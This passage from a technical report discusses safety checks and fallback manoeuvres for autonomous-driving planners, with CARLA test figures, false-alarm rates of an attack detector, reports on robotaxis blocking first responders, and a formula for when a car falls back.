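A check that blocks an action also has to give the car something else to do. *AutoAgent0* (2026) measured how much this matters in closed-loop CARLA tests. Its main planner is a conventional neural network with no retrieval store, and the tests involved unusual road situations rather than attacks.

| Added to the planner | Successful routes | Collisions per route |
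|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| Rule-based check, with braking after a rejection | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| The same, with better detection of objects | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| The same, with recovery manoeuvres | 83.4% | 0.145 |

The check alone prevented nearly four-fifths of the collisions, but slightly fewer routes succeeded because the car could often only stop. Better detection improved both figures. Recovery manoeuvres, such as reversing and then driving around an obstacle, freed many stuck cars but caused some extra collisions.

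An RSS braking layer had a similar side effect in a smaller comparison on 160 routes. It raised the driving score from 66.7 to 69.5 but lowered the share of successful routes from 63.8% to 55.6%. The comparison did not test RSS alone, because the layer's braking took effect only when it scored higher than the planner's path. In one scene with animals crossing the road, the planner's path scored higher than the layer's braking and was used instead, which shows why a safety check needs the authority to overrule the planner.

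Checking a batch of paths typically took 79 milliseconds, while a language model took almost five seconds to suggest a recovery manoeuvre. The car can therefore reject a bad path almost at once, but it needs a prepared fallback to use while it waits for the model's suggestion.

HUDSON wrongly flagged 7 of 100 normal scenes as attacks, sometimes just because the road was empty, and was needlessly cautious in 10. If one scene in 10,000 contained an attack, these rates would produce about 840 false alarms for every attack detected. If the car stopped at each alarm, false alarms alone would cause the disruption an attacker wants.

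Waiting for a warning to persist reduces false alarms but misses some dangers. One monitor in the *AutoAgent0* comparison intervened only after three warnings in a row. In a scene with a pedestrian in the lane, it did not reach three in a row, and the car hit the pedestrian.

Badly placed stops already cause trouble on the roads. In July 2026, the US road-safety regulator said it had identified a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders (Moon, 2026, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*). A new California rule penalises robotaxi companies whose vehicles block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). Neither report establishes that these were fallback manoeuvres, but a fallback that always stops in the lane would add to the problem.

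Stopping is not the only option. Lin and colleagues give the example of a motorway fallback that hands over to a cruise controller with a proven safe following distance, so the car keeps moving with the traffic. The right threshold also depends on the place. If p is the probability that the chosen action is dangerous, H the harm from carrying it out and S the harm from a needless fallback, the car should fall back when

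$$p>\frac{S}{S+H}$$

The threshold is about 1% on a quiet street, where a needless stop might do a hundredth of the harm of the dangerous action. It rises to 33% in a fast lane, where stopping might do half as much harm as the dangerous action. A fallback that keeps the car moving would lower it again.
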